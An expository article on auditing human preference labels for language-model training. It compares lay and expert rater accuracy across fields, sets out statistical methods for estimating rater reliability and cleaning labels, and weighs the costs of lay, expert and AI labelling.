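In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), by Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, English teachers rated human-written stories higher than a language model's, but crowdworkers did not distinguish the two, even after strict screening. Both groups had the same evidence, since a story has no hidden facts to check. Crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story and a model's story side by side, which gave them a standard to rate against.

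That supports the use of comparisons in preference data, where raters always see two answers. But the labels may still be poor when both answers come from the same model and share its weaknesses, because the rater then has no example of a better story.

Current models write far better than the one in that study, but trained readers still judge their writing differently from the public. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked graduate-trained writers and leading chatbots to imitate award-winning authors. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing for both style and quality, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing to the human imitations, and lay readers shifted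 in the same direction.

The reversal suggests that the experts were responding to the prose rather than to a general suspicion of machines. Their labels would be more useful to a developer who wants a model to write like a particular author, but they are less clearly better for a model meant to entertain the public. Lay readers who enjoy a story with a familiar plot aren't making a mistake in the way that crowdworkers are when they overlook a false statement in a summary.

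### How far experts in one profession agree

All these comparisons take expert opinion as the standard, but in some fields experts hardly agree with one another. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers to rate a model's advice on ten business decisions. Each manager scored every piece of advice from 1 to 5 on how well it kept to the constraints, how far they agreed with it, how well it was justified and how practical it was. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

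Uniformly high scores may again explain part of this. The managers' averages on the four scales were between 4.45 and 4.66, so most scores must have been 4s and 5s, which leaves little to rank. The managers may have agreed that the advice was good and disagreed only about small differences. Such disagreement still matters for preference labels, because when both answers are good, the label records a small difference of this kind.

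An average can still be useful when individuals agree this weakly. By the formula for averaged ratings, the average of 16 raters who correlate at 0.158 has a reliability of about 0.75. Anyone will correlate better with an average than with another individual, so the paper's comparison of an LLM judge's correlation with the managers' average (0.715) to the correlation between individual managers (0.158) favors the judge. By a rough calculation, a single manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still did better than that, but it was much stricter than the managers, and its scores came within one point of their average only 57.5% of the time.

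Ozturk Birim and colleagues found much better agreement when the question had a more definite answer. Three management scholars sorted 15 decision tasks by type and identified the kinds of ambiguity planted in them, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.73. The scholars had defined categories and could point to passages in the text, while the managers had to judge the quality of advice. How well experts agree may therefore depend at least as much on the question as on their profession.

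Expert software engineers can see the same differences between two programs and still disagree about which they prefer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), engineers compared 2,944 pairs of working Python programs. The programs in each pair differed by design in commenting, modularity (division into separate functions), readability or computational complexity. To take part, engineers first had to identify such differences in eight pairs without error. Then 73 of them rated which program they preferred, from 0 (strongly the first) to 5 (strongly the second), with three ratings per pair.

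| Quality that differed | Average gap between two engineers |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people rating at random on the six-point scale would differ by 1.94 points on average. The engineers' ratings were only slightly closer than that overall, and no closer on commenting. For one program that generates Fibonacci numbers, two engineers gave a 1, favouring the version with few comments, and the third gave a 5, favouring the version with many.

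Ignorance can't explain the engineers' disagreement, because they had shown they could recognise the differences and the instructions pointed them out. Even complexity, which seems purely technical, depends on assumptions, since some engineers may judge a program by its speed on the worst possible input and others by its speed on a typical one. Mokhova and colleagues avoid the usual agreement statistics, arguing that a subjective choice has no gold standard. The study had no lay raters, but it is hard to see how one could be less accurate than an engineer about the best number of comments.

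If experts disagree because they apply different standards, a developer might ask them to write those standards down. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored patent-based business proposals. The experts described their backgrounds, the criteria they used for each quality and their reasons in a few example cases. The researchers then adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores.

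The unadapted model predicted one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%. With the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%. When the researchers adapted the model by editing its internal parameters, adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Adding the experts' reasons as well still left accuracy lower for seven experts than using background information alone.

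Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalisations. The choice of model may also have contributed, since it was small and old by 2026 standards and a stronger one might make better use of written criteria. With only about 49 test proposals per expert, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Predictions were better for qualities that could be judged from the proposal itself than for those that required outside knowledge or a judgement of value. An expert estimating the market for an unbuilt product is judging something that isn't on the page, as is a lay rater assessing a medical answer.

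The table sets the fields side by side. Its figures come from different measures and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Field | Where errors show | Lay or hurried raters | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | In the article and the summary | Alpha with experts between −0.39 and 0.06 | Alpha 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Translation | Mostly in a comparison of both languages | Ranked a machine above two human translations from Chinese | About 0.41 to 0.58 for pairs of professionals |
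| Emotional support | In the reply, behind a warm tone | Caught 60% of confirmed endorsement | Kappa 0.40 for endorsing, 0.80 for soothing |
| Medical advice | Often only in outside knowledge | Rated inaccurate answers about as highly as doctors' answers | Not measured on the same scale |
| Correctness of code | In the results of thorough tests | Hurried programmers accepted 48% of wrong programs after tuning | Correlation of 0.63 between judges |
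| Style of code | Visible to programmers, but with no single right answer | Not tested | Average gap of 1.74 on a 0–5 scale |
| Fiction | On the page, and partly a matter of taste | Did not separate human from model stories seen singly | Not measured on the same scale |
| Management advice | In the consequences, if anywhere | Not tested | Average rank correlation of 0.158 |

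## How to audit the quality of preference labels

Non-expert labels range from nearly as good as expert ones to nearly worthless, depending on the field, so developers can't judge their own labels from published figures and have to measure them. They can start with cheap checks while raters are still working, which mostly catch people who aren't trying. Expert relabelling costs more but gives the most direct estimate of how many labels in the dataset are wrong.

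### Checks while raters are working

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports that crowdsourcing projects commonly mix in items with known answers, and also use attention checks, minimum times, reputation scores and entry qualifications. For preference labels, a known-answer item is a pair with an undisputed winner, such as a sound answer next to one about a different subject. If each rater sees ten such pairs and must get at least eight right, someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, a rater who is right 70% of the time passes 38% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes 93%. Ten items therefore remove most random clickers but don't reliably separate a mediocre rater from a good one.

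Undisputed pairs also tend to be easy. A rater who notices that an answer is off topic may still miss a wrong dose in a fluent one. An expert can make harder items by planting one specific error in a good answer, which tests whether raters notice that kind of error. Questions of taste have no known answer, so grading raters against an answer key only teaches them to guess what the developer likes.

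Hidden repeats measure a rater's consistency without an answer key. The auditor shows a rater the same pair again after a few days and counts how often the choice stays the same. This reveals random clicking, which gives the same choice half the time, and preferences too weak to last that long. It doesn't reveal a consistent bias, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice. Twenty repeats per rater are too few to rank individuals, because a rater whose true repeat rate is 70% will usually match on anywhere from 10 to 18 of them. Across 50 raters, however, there are 1,000 repeats, enough to estimate the average repeat rate to within about three percentage points.

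Some of the repeated comparisons should swap the positions of the two answers. A rater who always clicks on the left will choose the same answer again if the order stays the same, but the other answer if it is swapped. If raters choose the same answer 75% of the time when the order stays the same but only 65% after a swap, position probably accounts for the difference.

A developer who randomises the order can also check that each side wins about equally often. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined MultiPref's helpfulness labels by simple voting. The first-listed answer won 59.5% of pairs and the second won 28.2%. Raters may have tended to choose the first answer, or the dataset may list a stronger model first more often. A record of which answer each rater saw on each side would help distinguish these explanations.

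Timing data can show that a rater didn't read the answers. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who chooses after 15 seconds can't have read both in full. A long delay is weaker evidence that the rater did read them, because the rater may have been doing something else. When Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before choosing, many still missed obvious errors.

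*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk project that used several of these checks. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks, and gave a two-way label, their confidence and a short explanation. The researchers still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 assignments (49.2%). Approved assignments took three minutes on average, and all assignments together averaged 2 minutes 20 seconds, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds for the rejected ones. The main reasons for rejection included copied text and missing or meaningless explanations, problems that a label alone would not have revealed. Asking for explanations therefore helps catch people who did no work, although a fluent explanation is poor evidence of why someone made a choice.

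#### Labels copied from a chatbot

A rater may also ask a chatbot which answer is better and copy its verdict. The developer then pays for human judgement but gets an LLM's without being told. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) reported that crowdworkers widely used language models for tasks that involved writing, and noted that people and software both have trouble recognising AI-written text. Preference labels are even harder to check, because a click contains no text. The Mechanical Turk project disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut to discourage the practice, but a worker could still photograph the screen.

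Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test for multiple-choice labels. The developer has a language model label the same items, then checks whether workers agree with one another more than the model's labels can explain. Suppose the model is right on 75% of pairs, two careful workers are each right on 80%, and all their errors are independent. When the model picks answer A, each worker picks B 35% of the time, but this rises to 54% if the other worker has picked B, because both tend to catch the model's mistakes. Two workers who copy the model and occasionally click at random show no such link.

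The test's mathematical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about how workers cheat. If workers copied from a model other than the developer's, their shared answers could look like independent knowledge.

### What agreement can show

When several people label the same pairs, the developer can calculate how often they agree. Suppose two raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. On a two-way choice they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability a,

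agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 72% implies an accuracy of about 83% if the developer assumes that raters do better than chance. Without that assumption, an accuracy of 17% fits equally well, because two raters who are usually wrong also agree often.

The assumption of independence matters more in practice. Suppose that on one pair in ten, a confident falsehood fools both raters, so they agree on the wrong answer. To reach 72% agreement overall, they need to agree on only 69% of the remaining pairs, which means each rater is right on 81% of those. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 73%, ten points lower than the simple formula suggests, and the developer could not detect this from the agreement rate.

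*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) compares how much labellers agreed with each other against an outside expert's judgement of their labels. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages from educators, choosing any that applied from a list of 72 codes. The overlap between two sets of codes, measured from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would normally count against the models. But an education researcher who compared the human and model sets without knowing their source preferred each about equally often (51.5% and 48.5%). For several codes, the people had agreed on a reading that the expert rejected.

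The study tested tagging rather than choosing between answers, and its result depends on one expert, who may have unusual views. It still shows how a panel can train together, agree reasonably well and share a mistake. The three human coders had gone through three rounds of calibration, which improves agreement whether or not their shared interpretation is correct.

### Expert relabelling of a random sample

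A developer can estimate the flip rate directly by having a domain expert re-judge a random sample of labelled pairs. The expert shouldn't see the original label and should be able to call two answers equally good or equally bad, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. For factual prompts, the expert also needs references and enough time, or the audit will compare one hurried judgement with another.

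Suppose the expert reverses 50 of 200 labels. The estimated flip rate is 25%, and the usual 95% interval is

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200)

or about 19% to 31%. That is wide enough to matter. Under the formula for random errors, a flip rate of 19% means the developer needs 2.6 times as many labels as with clean data, and a rate of 31% means 6.9 times as many. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many relabelled pairs.

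Some reversals will be the expert's mistakes. If the expert independently errs on 10% of pairs, a reversal rate of 25% corresponds to a flip rate of about 19% among the original raters. Having a second expert judge the same sample helps estimate the experts' error rate, since two experts who each independently err on 10% of pairs agree on 82% of them. If they agree on far fewer, the pairs may be questions of taste, for which a flip rate has little meaning.

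The developer should also look at what the reversed labels have in common. If the lay rater had chosen the longer answer in 40 of the 50 reversals, random slips would be an unlikely explanation, because they would produce about 25 such choices, or fewer if the better answer is usually the longer one.

An average can also hide a high reversal rate on one kind of prompt. If 5% of prompts are medical, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. Six reversals out of ten would be alarming, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. A developer who worries about medical answers should sample extra medical pairs, report their reversal rate separately, and weight it at 5% when calculating the overall rate.

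### Estimating each rater's reliability

Experts can relabel only a small share of a large dataset. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels alone. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when the truth is A, B or a tie. One rater may recognise a win for A 95% of the time but a win for B only 70%, which suggests a habit of choosing the first answer. Another may label too many pairs as ties.

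The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the raters:

1. Start with the majority label on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Fill in each rater's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the provisional truth. Also record how common each true label is across the dataset, which gives the priors.
3. For each pair, calculate the probability of each possible truth. Multiply its prior by every rater's probability of giving the label they gave if that were the truth, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the posterior.
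4. Update the confusion matrices and priors using these probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat from step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, two raters who are right 60% of the time pick B, and A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand. If A is better, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although the majority chose B. In the next update, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy to outweigh the one with 90% accuracy.

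An auditor can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another. If these three raters make independent errors, the accurate one agrees with each of the others on 58% of two-way choices, while the other two agree with each other on 52%.

This reasoning fails when raters share a bias. Suppose a pharmacist and four lay raters judge the same pairs. All five are right on 80% of the pairs, but on the other 20% the four lay raters choose a confident but false answer and only the pharmacist is right. Judged against the majority labels, the lay raters look 100% accurate and the pharmacist 80% accurate, when the reverse is true. The updates never correct this, because the labels are fully consistent with the wrong accuracy estimates. The developer can correct it by holding the true labels fixed on pairs that experts have checked, provided those pairs include enough of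 the misleading ones.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters in another way, using the main pattern in how their choices vary together. With simulated raters on robot-control tasks, this usually gave better results than majority voting, especially when raters' error rates differed widely. This method too assumes that raters make errors independently and that most of them broadly share the right goal. But it can also identify a minority that consistently disagrees with the rest. A developer could then find out whether those raters are careless, have different tastes or, like the pharmacist, know something the others don't.

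#### Whether the estimates improve a model

Huang and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to prepare labels for DPO and related training methods. Their procedure, RGPO, replaces majority labels with the most probable true label and drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie. It then gives more weight to the remaining pairs when reliable raters agree about them. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, after DPO on MultiPref, against older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks.

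| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple voting, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels. Weighting helped a little when added to them but did almost nothing alone, perhaps because it is mild. Huang and colleagues' formula gives an evenly split pair at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

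Dropping ties may explain part of the gain from the new labels. RGPO classed 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under simple voting, so it trained on fewer and presumably clearer pairs. The simpler filter of removing the least confident labels recovered about half the gain on Arena-Hard but less on AlpacaEval 2. Using simple disagreement to remove the same number of pairs would show more clearly what the reliability estimates add.

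Results elsewhere were mostly positive but uneven. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO. For example, adding RGPO to SimPO on MultiPref raised the length-adjusted win rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B from 73.1% to 80.1%. With ordinary DPO on MultiPref, however, adding RGPO lowered the same model's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. On HelpSteer2, Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 31.6% before any preference tuning, 12.3% after SimPO alone, and 25.6% after SimPO with RGPO.

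HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. They found that scoring patterns differed between positions, which suggests that the positions carry some information. But several people may have supplied the labels in one position, so the resulting scores can't be treated as measures of any one person's reliability.

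Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training the model. They assume that a rater of skill β gives the label the model would predict with probability β and otherwise guesses among the K options:

P(label y) = β × P_model(y) + (1 − β) / K

Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. The model's predictions link raters who never judged the same item, so the method works with only one label per item, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs several.

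REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons on three sets of real crowd labels, which covered personal attacks, toxicity and the tone of film reviews. Its lead averaged 2.9 points and reached 7.7 at most. Where several labels were available, the alternatives included majority voting and Dawid–Skene. The researchers had built each pool from the raters who agreed most and least with a trusted answer key, so reliability varied far more than it would in a screened workforce. Voting can make results worse when raters are this uneven. On the toxicity data, a model trained on majority labels scored 66.6%, while one trained on all the individual labels scored 70.8%.

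REALM did not improve results on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion by 82 trained raters of similar quality. Its scores were within half a point of the best alternative's. When raters are about equally reliable, there is no reason to trust one more than another. A developer who has already trained and screened raters to a common standard can expect little from methods that trust some raters more than others.

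The experiments covered classification with fixed categories, not preferences between answers. With two options, the method's estimate of a rater's absolute skill can also be far off. In one simulated test, the estimate was 0.28 for a rater whose true accuracy was 0.9, although the method still ranked the raters correctly. Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated consistent mistakes, but each rater made a different one, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when most raters make the same mistake.

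### Auditing a finished dataset

People who download a public dataset can't test its raters, but they can search for labels that look wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports a 39% noise estimate for Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF, from a program called Cleanlab. Such programs typically train a model on part of the data and flag labels in the rest that contradict its confident predictions. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, the first of NVIDIA's rated datasets.

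HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, and the analysis counts twice as many samples (321,600), so it seems to have treated each answer separately, as good if chosen and bad if rejected. A poor answer that beat a worse one would then look like an error, so the contrast doesn't mean that Anthropic's raters made eleven times as many mistakes. HelpSteer's raters scored single answers from 0 to 4, which suits this kind of test much better.

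Even the best possible model can disagree with correct labels. If 61% of people prefer answer A on every pair, that model always predicts A, and 39% of labels will differ from its prediction even if no one made a mistake. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that labels are good either. The same analysis flagged only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, perhaps because another model can easily predict them. If nearly all raters preferred longer answers, the flagged labels would be those that favored shorter ones, including some from people who had checked the content.

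In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) matched each HH-RLHF pair with 15 others that had similar prompts. They then measured how well a language model predicted the recorded choice, first without an example and then with each of the 15 as a worked example. They flagged the 5.3% of pairs on which the examples had the most unusual effect in either direction. Finally, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judge which label, if either, was wrong.

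Gemini classified 32.4% of flagged labels as faulty, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. The flags were therefore useful, but about two thirds of them were false alarms even by Gemini's classification. The 14.9% is also an estimate of the error rate in HH-RLHF, and it is far below 39% and closer to the 10% setting that worked best for Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

The number of errors an audit finds depends heavily on which models judge the labels and how many must agree. In the dataset's test portion, Gemini alone flagged 191 errors. The count fell to 118 when Song and colleagues required at least one of two other models to agree, and to 38 when they required all three to agree. The three models gave the same verdict on 48% of pairs and differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. No person rechecked the labels, so the audit can't show which model was closest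 to careful human judgement.

#### Deleting or flipping suspect labels

Song and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on four versions of the data, with one full training run per version. Its accuracy on the original test labels was 68.5% with no cleaning, 68.8% after they deleted the labels Gemini had judged wrong, and 69.0% after they flipped those labels where possible. Deleting every flagged pair without a Gemini check also gave 68.8%. The best version made about 43 more correct predictions out of 8,535 than the uncleaned one. Large gains were unlikely, since Gemini had identified problems with only about 2.4% of the training pairs.

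Flipping a label is riskier than deleting it, because a mistaken flip creates a new error. If 32% of flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves about 68% of them wrong. Flipping makes sense only for labels that, after a closer look, are more likely wrong than right.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning preference labels. Some delete or flip a label whenever an LLM judge scores the rejected answer higher. Another trains reward models on the dataset and discards the 10% to 40% of pairs in which the chosen answer has the smallest lead over the rejected one. The researchers tried several percentages and reported the best result, so the share removed is not an estimate of how many labels were wrong. Both approaches also move human labels closer to a model's opinion, which defeats the purpose if the developer collected them to learn how people differ from models.

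### Which features the labels reward

A dataset with few individual errors can still teach a model a bad habit, so an audit should also check what the chosen answers have in common. Earlier analyses tested features researchers had chosen in advance, such as length or agreement with the user. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features automatically. They convert answers into lists of numbers and use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each list as a combination of a few recurring features. They then describe these features in words and test which ones predict people's choices.

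The method separately measures how the two answers in a pair tend to differ and which differences people reward. If both answers always have the same tone, the labels can't reveal a preference about tone, however carefully people choose. Across seven datasets, a few readable features accounted for most of the predictable preference signal. One such feature in an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, was a multi-paragraph answer with headers.

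Movva and colleagues also found that visitors to Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Anthropic's raters, by contrast, consistently preferred an unhelpful answer to a harmful one, according to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). This can teach a model to associate safety with unrelated features of unhelpful answers. Reward models trained on the two datasets could therefore learn different poor rules about refusals.

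*Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a related method that condenses a dataset into a short list of written principles. A language model is then used to reproduce the original labels from the principles alone. If it reproduces most of them, and one of the principles amounts to "prefer the more confident answer", the developer has a bias to investigate.

These audits find correlations, and two answers usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet equally well. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, an audit may report a preference for length among people who cared only about accuracy.

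Auditors can show raters what a model inferred from each choice and let them correct it. When Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, the corrections helped to predict later choices. The method may work less well for answers from language models, because the 15 features the researchers found for such answers captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14% to 17% in the other subjects they tried. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so a stronger test is to edit one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone and see whether raters change their choice.

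### What to do with contested pairs

An audit usually leaves many pairs on which raters disagree without a clear mistake. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how useful such pairs are for training reward models, using comparisons of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The 22 raters split evenly on one pair and all chose the same summary on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of levels and a random selection.

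The reward model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. When the researchers used the reward models to tune a small summariser, the ranking was the same at both ends on measures of word overlap with human summaries. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that unanimous pairs often differ in obvious ways, so a model learns only superficial features from them, while it learns finer distinctions from harder pairs.

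The mixed set's advantage may be partly due to the test pairs, which were selected at random and so resembled the mixed and random training sets more than the extreme ones. The advantage also depended on which quality was being judged. Compared with experts' ratings of news summaries, the model trained on the mixed set ranked coherence better than the one trained on high-agreement pairs, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.35. The high-agreement model did much better on consistency with the source article, at 0.75 against 0.35. A developer who cares most about factual accuracy may therefore want more clear-cut pairs.

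The best way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Dropping a pair loses little when the answers are nearly equal in quality, and Gao and colleagues found that dropping such pairs helps if label errors are concentrated among them. When people disagree about taste, a majority label discards information about how many prefer each answer. If the developer trains on all five votes from a 3–2 split, the loss is lowest when the winner's score is higher by log(3/2), or about 0.4. With a majority label, training pushes the scores apart as if the vote had been 5–0.

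Factual disputes need different treatment, because the minority may be right. If four lay raters accept a wrong drug dose and a pharmacist rejects it, the majority label favours the wrong dose. Down-weighting or dropping the pair reduces the harm but doesn't teach the model the correct dose. The developer should send such pairs to someone who can check the fact, but can find them only if the dataset records who cast each vote.

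### What a dataset should publish

Many public datasets leave out the information needed for these checks. Chhan and colleagues note that well-known preference datasets omit rater identifiers, and Huang and colleagues had to use stand-ins for information missing from HelpSteer2. The most useful details are easy to publish because labelling projects normally record them already.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
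|---|---|
| A stable code for each rater | Estimate reliability and find groups who share a habit |
| The rater's pool and relevant qualifications | Compare lay and expert labels on the same pairs |
| Every individual label, including ties | Recalculate agreement and try other ways to handle contested pairs |
| Display order and time spent | Look for position habits and labels given too fast |
| Instructions, screening tests and exclusion rules | Judge how far agreement reflects training to one standard |
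| Hidden repeats and expert audits, with sample sizes by subject | Estimate self-consistency and the flip rate |

A rater code is most informative when the project assigns pairs at random within each pool. If one rater gets all the hard pairs, their low agreement may be due to the difficulty of the pairs rather than to the rater. The project should also give at least some pairs to both lay raters and experts, as in MultiPref.

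Publishing these details creates a privacy risk. A code combined with age, country and profession could identify someone in a small pool, such as its only Korean-speaking cardiologist. Developers can reduce the risk by using random codes that aren't linked to any platform account and by describing qualifications broadly ("physician" instead of "cardiologist"). They can also leave out personal details irrelevant to the labels.

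## Dividing the work among lay raters, experts and AI models

A developer can use an audit to estimate how often each pool of raters mislabels each kind of prompt. The developer can then use those error rates and the price of a label to estimate how many correct labels a fixed budget will buy.

### What a useful label costs

When errors are random, a pool with flip rate ε has to supply 1/(1 − 2ε)² labels for each clean label it replaces. Multiplying by the price of one label, c, gives the cost of the same amount of information:

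cost per clean label = c / (1 − 2ε)²

Suppose, for illustration, that a lay label costs $1, an expert label costs $10 and experts have a flip rate of 5%. Then $10,000 buys 1,000 expert labels, which are equivalent to 810 clean ones, at $12.35 per clean label. The table shows what the same budget buys from lay raters.

| Lay flip rate | Cost per clean label | Clean labels that $10,000 replaces |
|---|---|---|
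| 10% | $1.56 | 6,400 |
| 20% | $2.78 | 3,600 |
| 30% | $6.25 | 1,600 |
| 40% | $25.00 | 400 |

At a lay flip rate of 20%, lay labels carry more than four times as much information as expert labels for the same money. Experts become better value only when that rate exceeds about 36%.

This calculation leaves out the cost of producing the pairs. If people write the prompts and each new pair costs $5, a lay label costs $6 in total and an expert label $15. At a lay flip rate of 20%, a clean label then costs $16.67 from lay raters and $18.52 from experts. At 25%, experts are cheaper. Lay labels are therefore the best value when prompts are plentiful, for example when they come from users.

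Real pay varies even more than the invented prices. Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark of answers about images. At three minutes a label, these rates come to $0.80 and $12.50. If the experts again have a flip rate of 5%, lay labels are the better buy up to a flip rate of about 39%. If the expert takes ten minutes instead of three, to check the facts, the limit rises to 44%. These wages don't include the labelling company's fees, which a developer also pays.

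Raters with advanced degrees don't always cost much more. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who had to have a master's degree or a PhD, started at $21 an hour, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. If a $16 rater has a flip rate of 20%, a $21 rater working at the same speed is worth the extra money at a flip rate below about 16%. But a degree may not improve labels outside its field, such as a literature graduate's labels on drug doses.

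### When no number of cheap labels is enough

The cost formula assumes random errors, so it fails when a confident falsehood misleads most lay raters. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, and on 500 of them, all about drug safety, lay raters choose the worse answer 60% of the time. If the developer collects 25 lay labels for one of these pairs, there is an 85% chance that the majority will favour the worse answer. With 101 labels, the chance rises to 98%.

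At the illustrative prices, one lay label on every pair costs $10,000. If the flip rate on the 9,500 pairs that aren't about drugs is 20%, their labels are as useful as 3,420 clean ones, but the labels on the drug pairs train the model to prefer the wrong answers. The developer could instead spend $5,000 on expert labels for the drug pairs and $5,000 on lay labels for 5,000 of the others. That buys the equivalent of 405 clean labels on drugs and 1,800 on everything else. The model gets about half as much feedback on ordinary prompts but correct feedback on drugs, which is probably worth it if users will ask about drugs.

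Even with an average flip rate below 50%, systematic errors can teach a reward model the wrong thing. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested simple rules as a source of almost free preference labels. On a tenth of Anthropic's public dataset, a rule based on length matched the human choice 52.4% of the time when it produced a label. If its errors were random, about 450 such labels would replace one clean label, which might be affordable because the rule costs nothing to run. But the errors all favour length, so a reward model trained only on those labels would learn to score length. In the paper, adding labels from several combined rules to human or AI labels helped reward models when the original dataset was small, but helped less as it grew.

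### Sending prompts to the right rater

A developer has to identify drug questions before sending them to experts. Suppose a program finds 90% of them, experts mislabel 5% of those, and lay raters mislabel 60% of the rest. The flip rate on drug questions is then 10.5%, low enough for ordinary training to work. The danger is that the missed questions could form a group of their own, labelled almost entirely by lay raters. For example, the program will easily recognise a question that names two medicines, but may miss one about whether a herbal tea is safe before an operation.

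Raters can also do the sorting themselves by skipping prompts they don't understand, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. In December 2024 Google restricted this option for GlobalLogic contractors who evaluated its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Contractors had previously been instructed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked subject knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the prompt contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

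One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work in aggregate. By Google's account, the ratings were used for evaluation rather than training.

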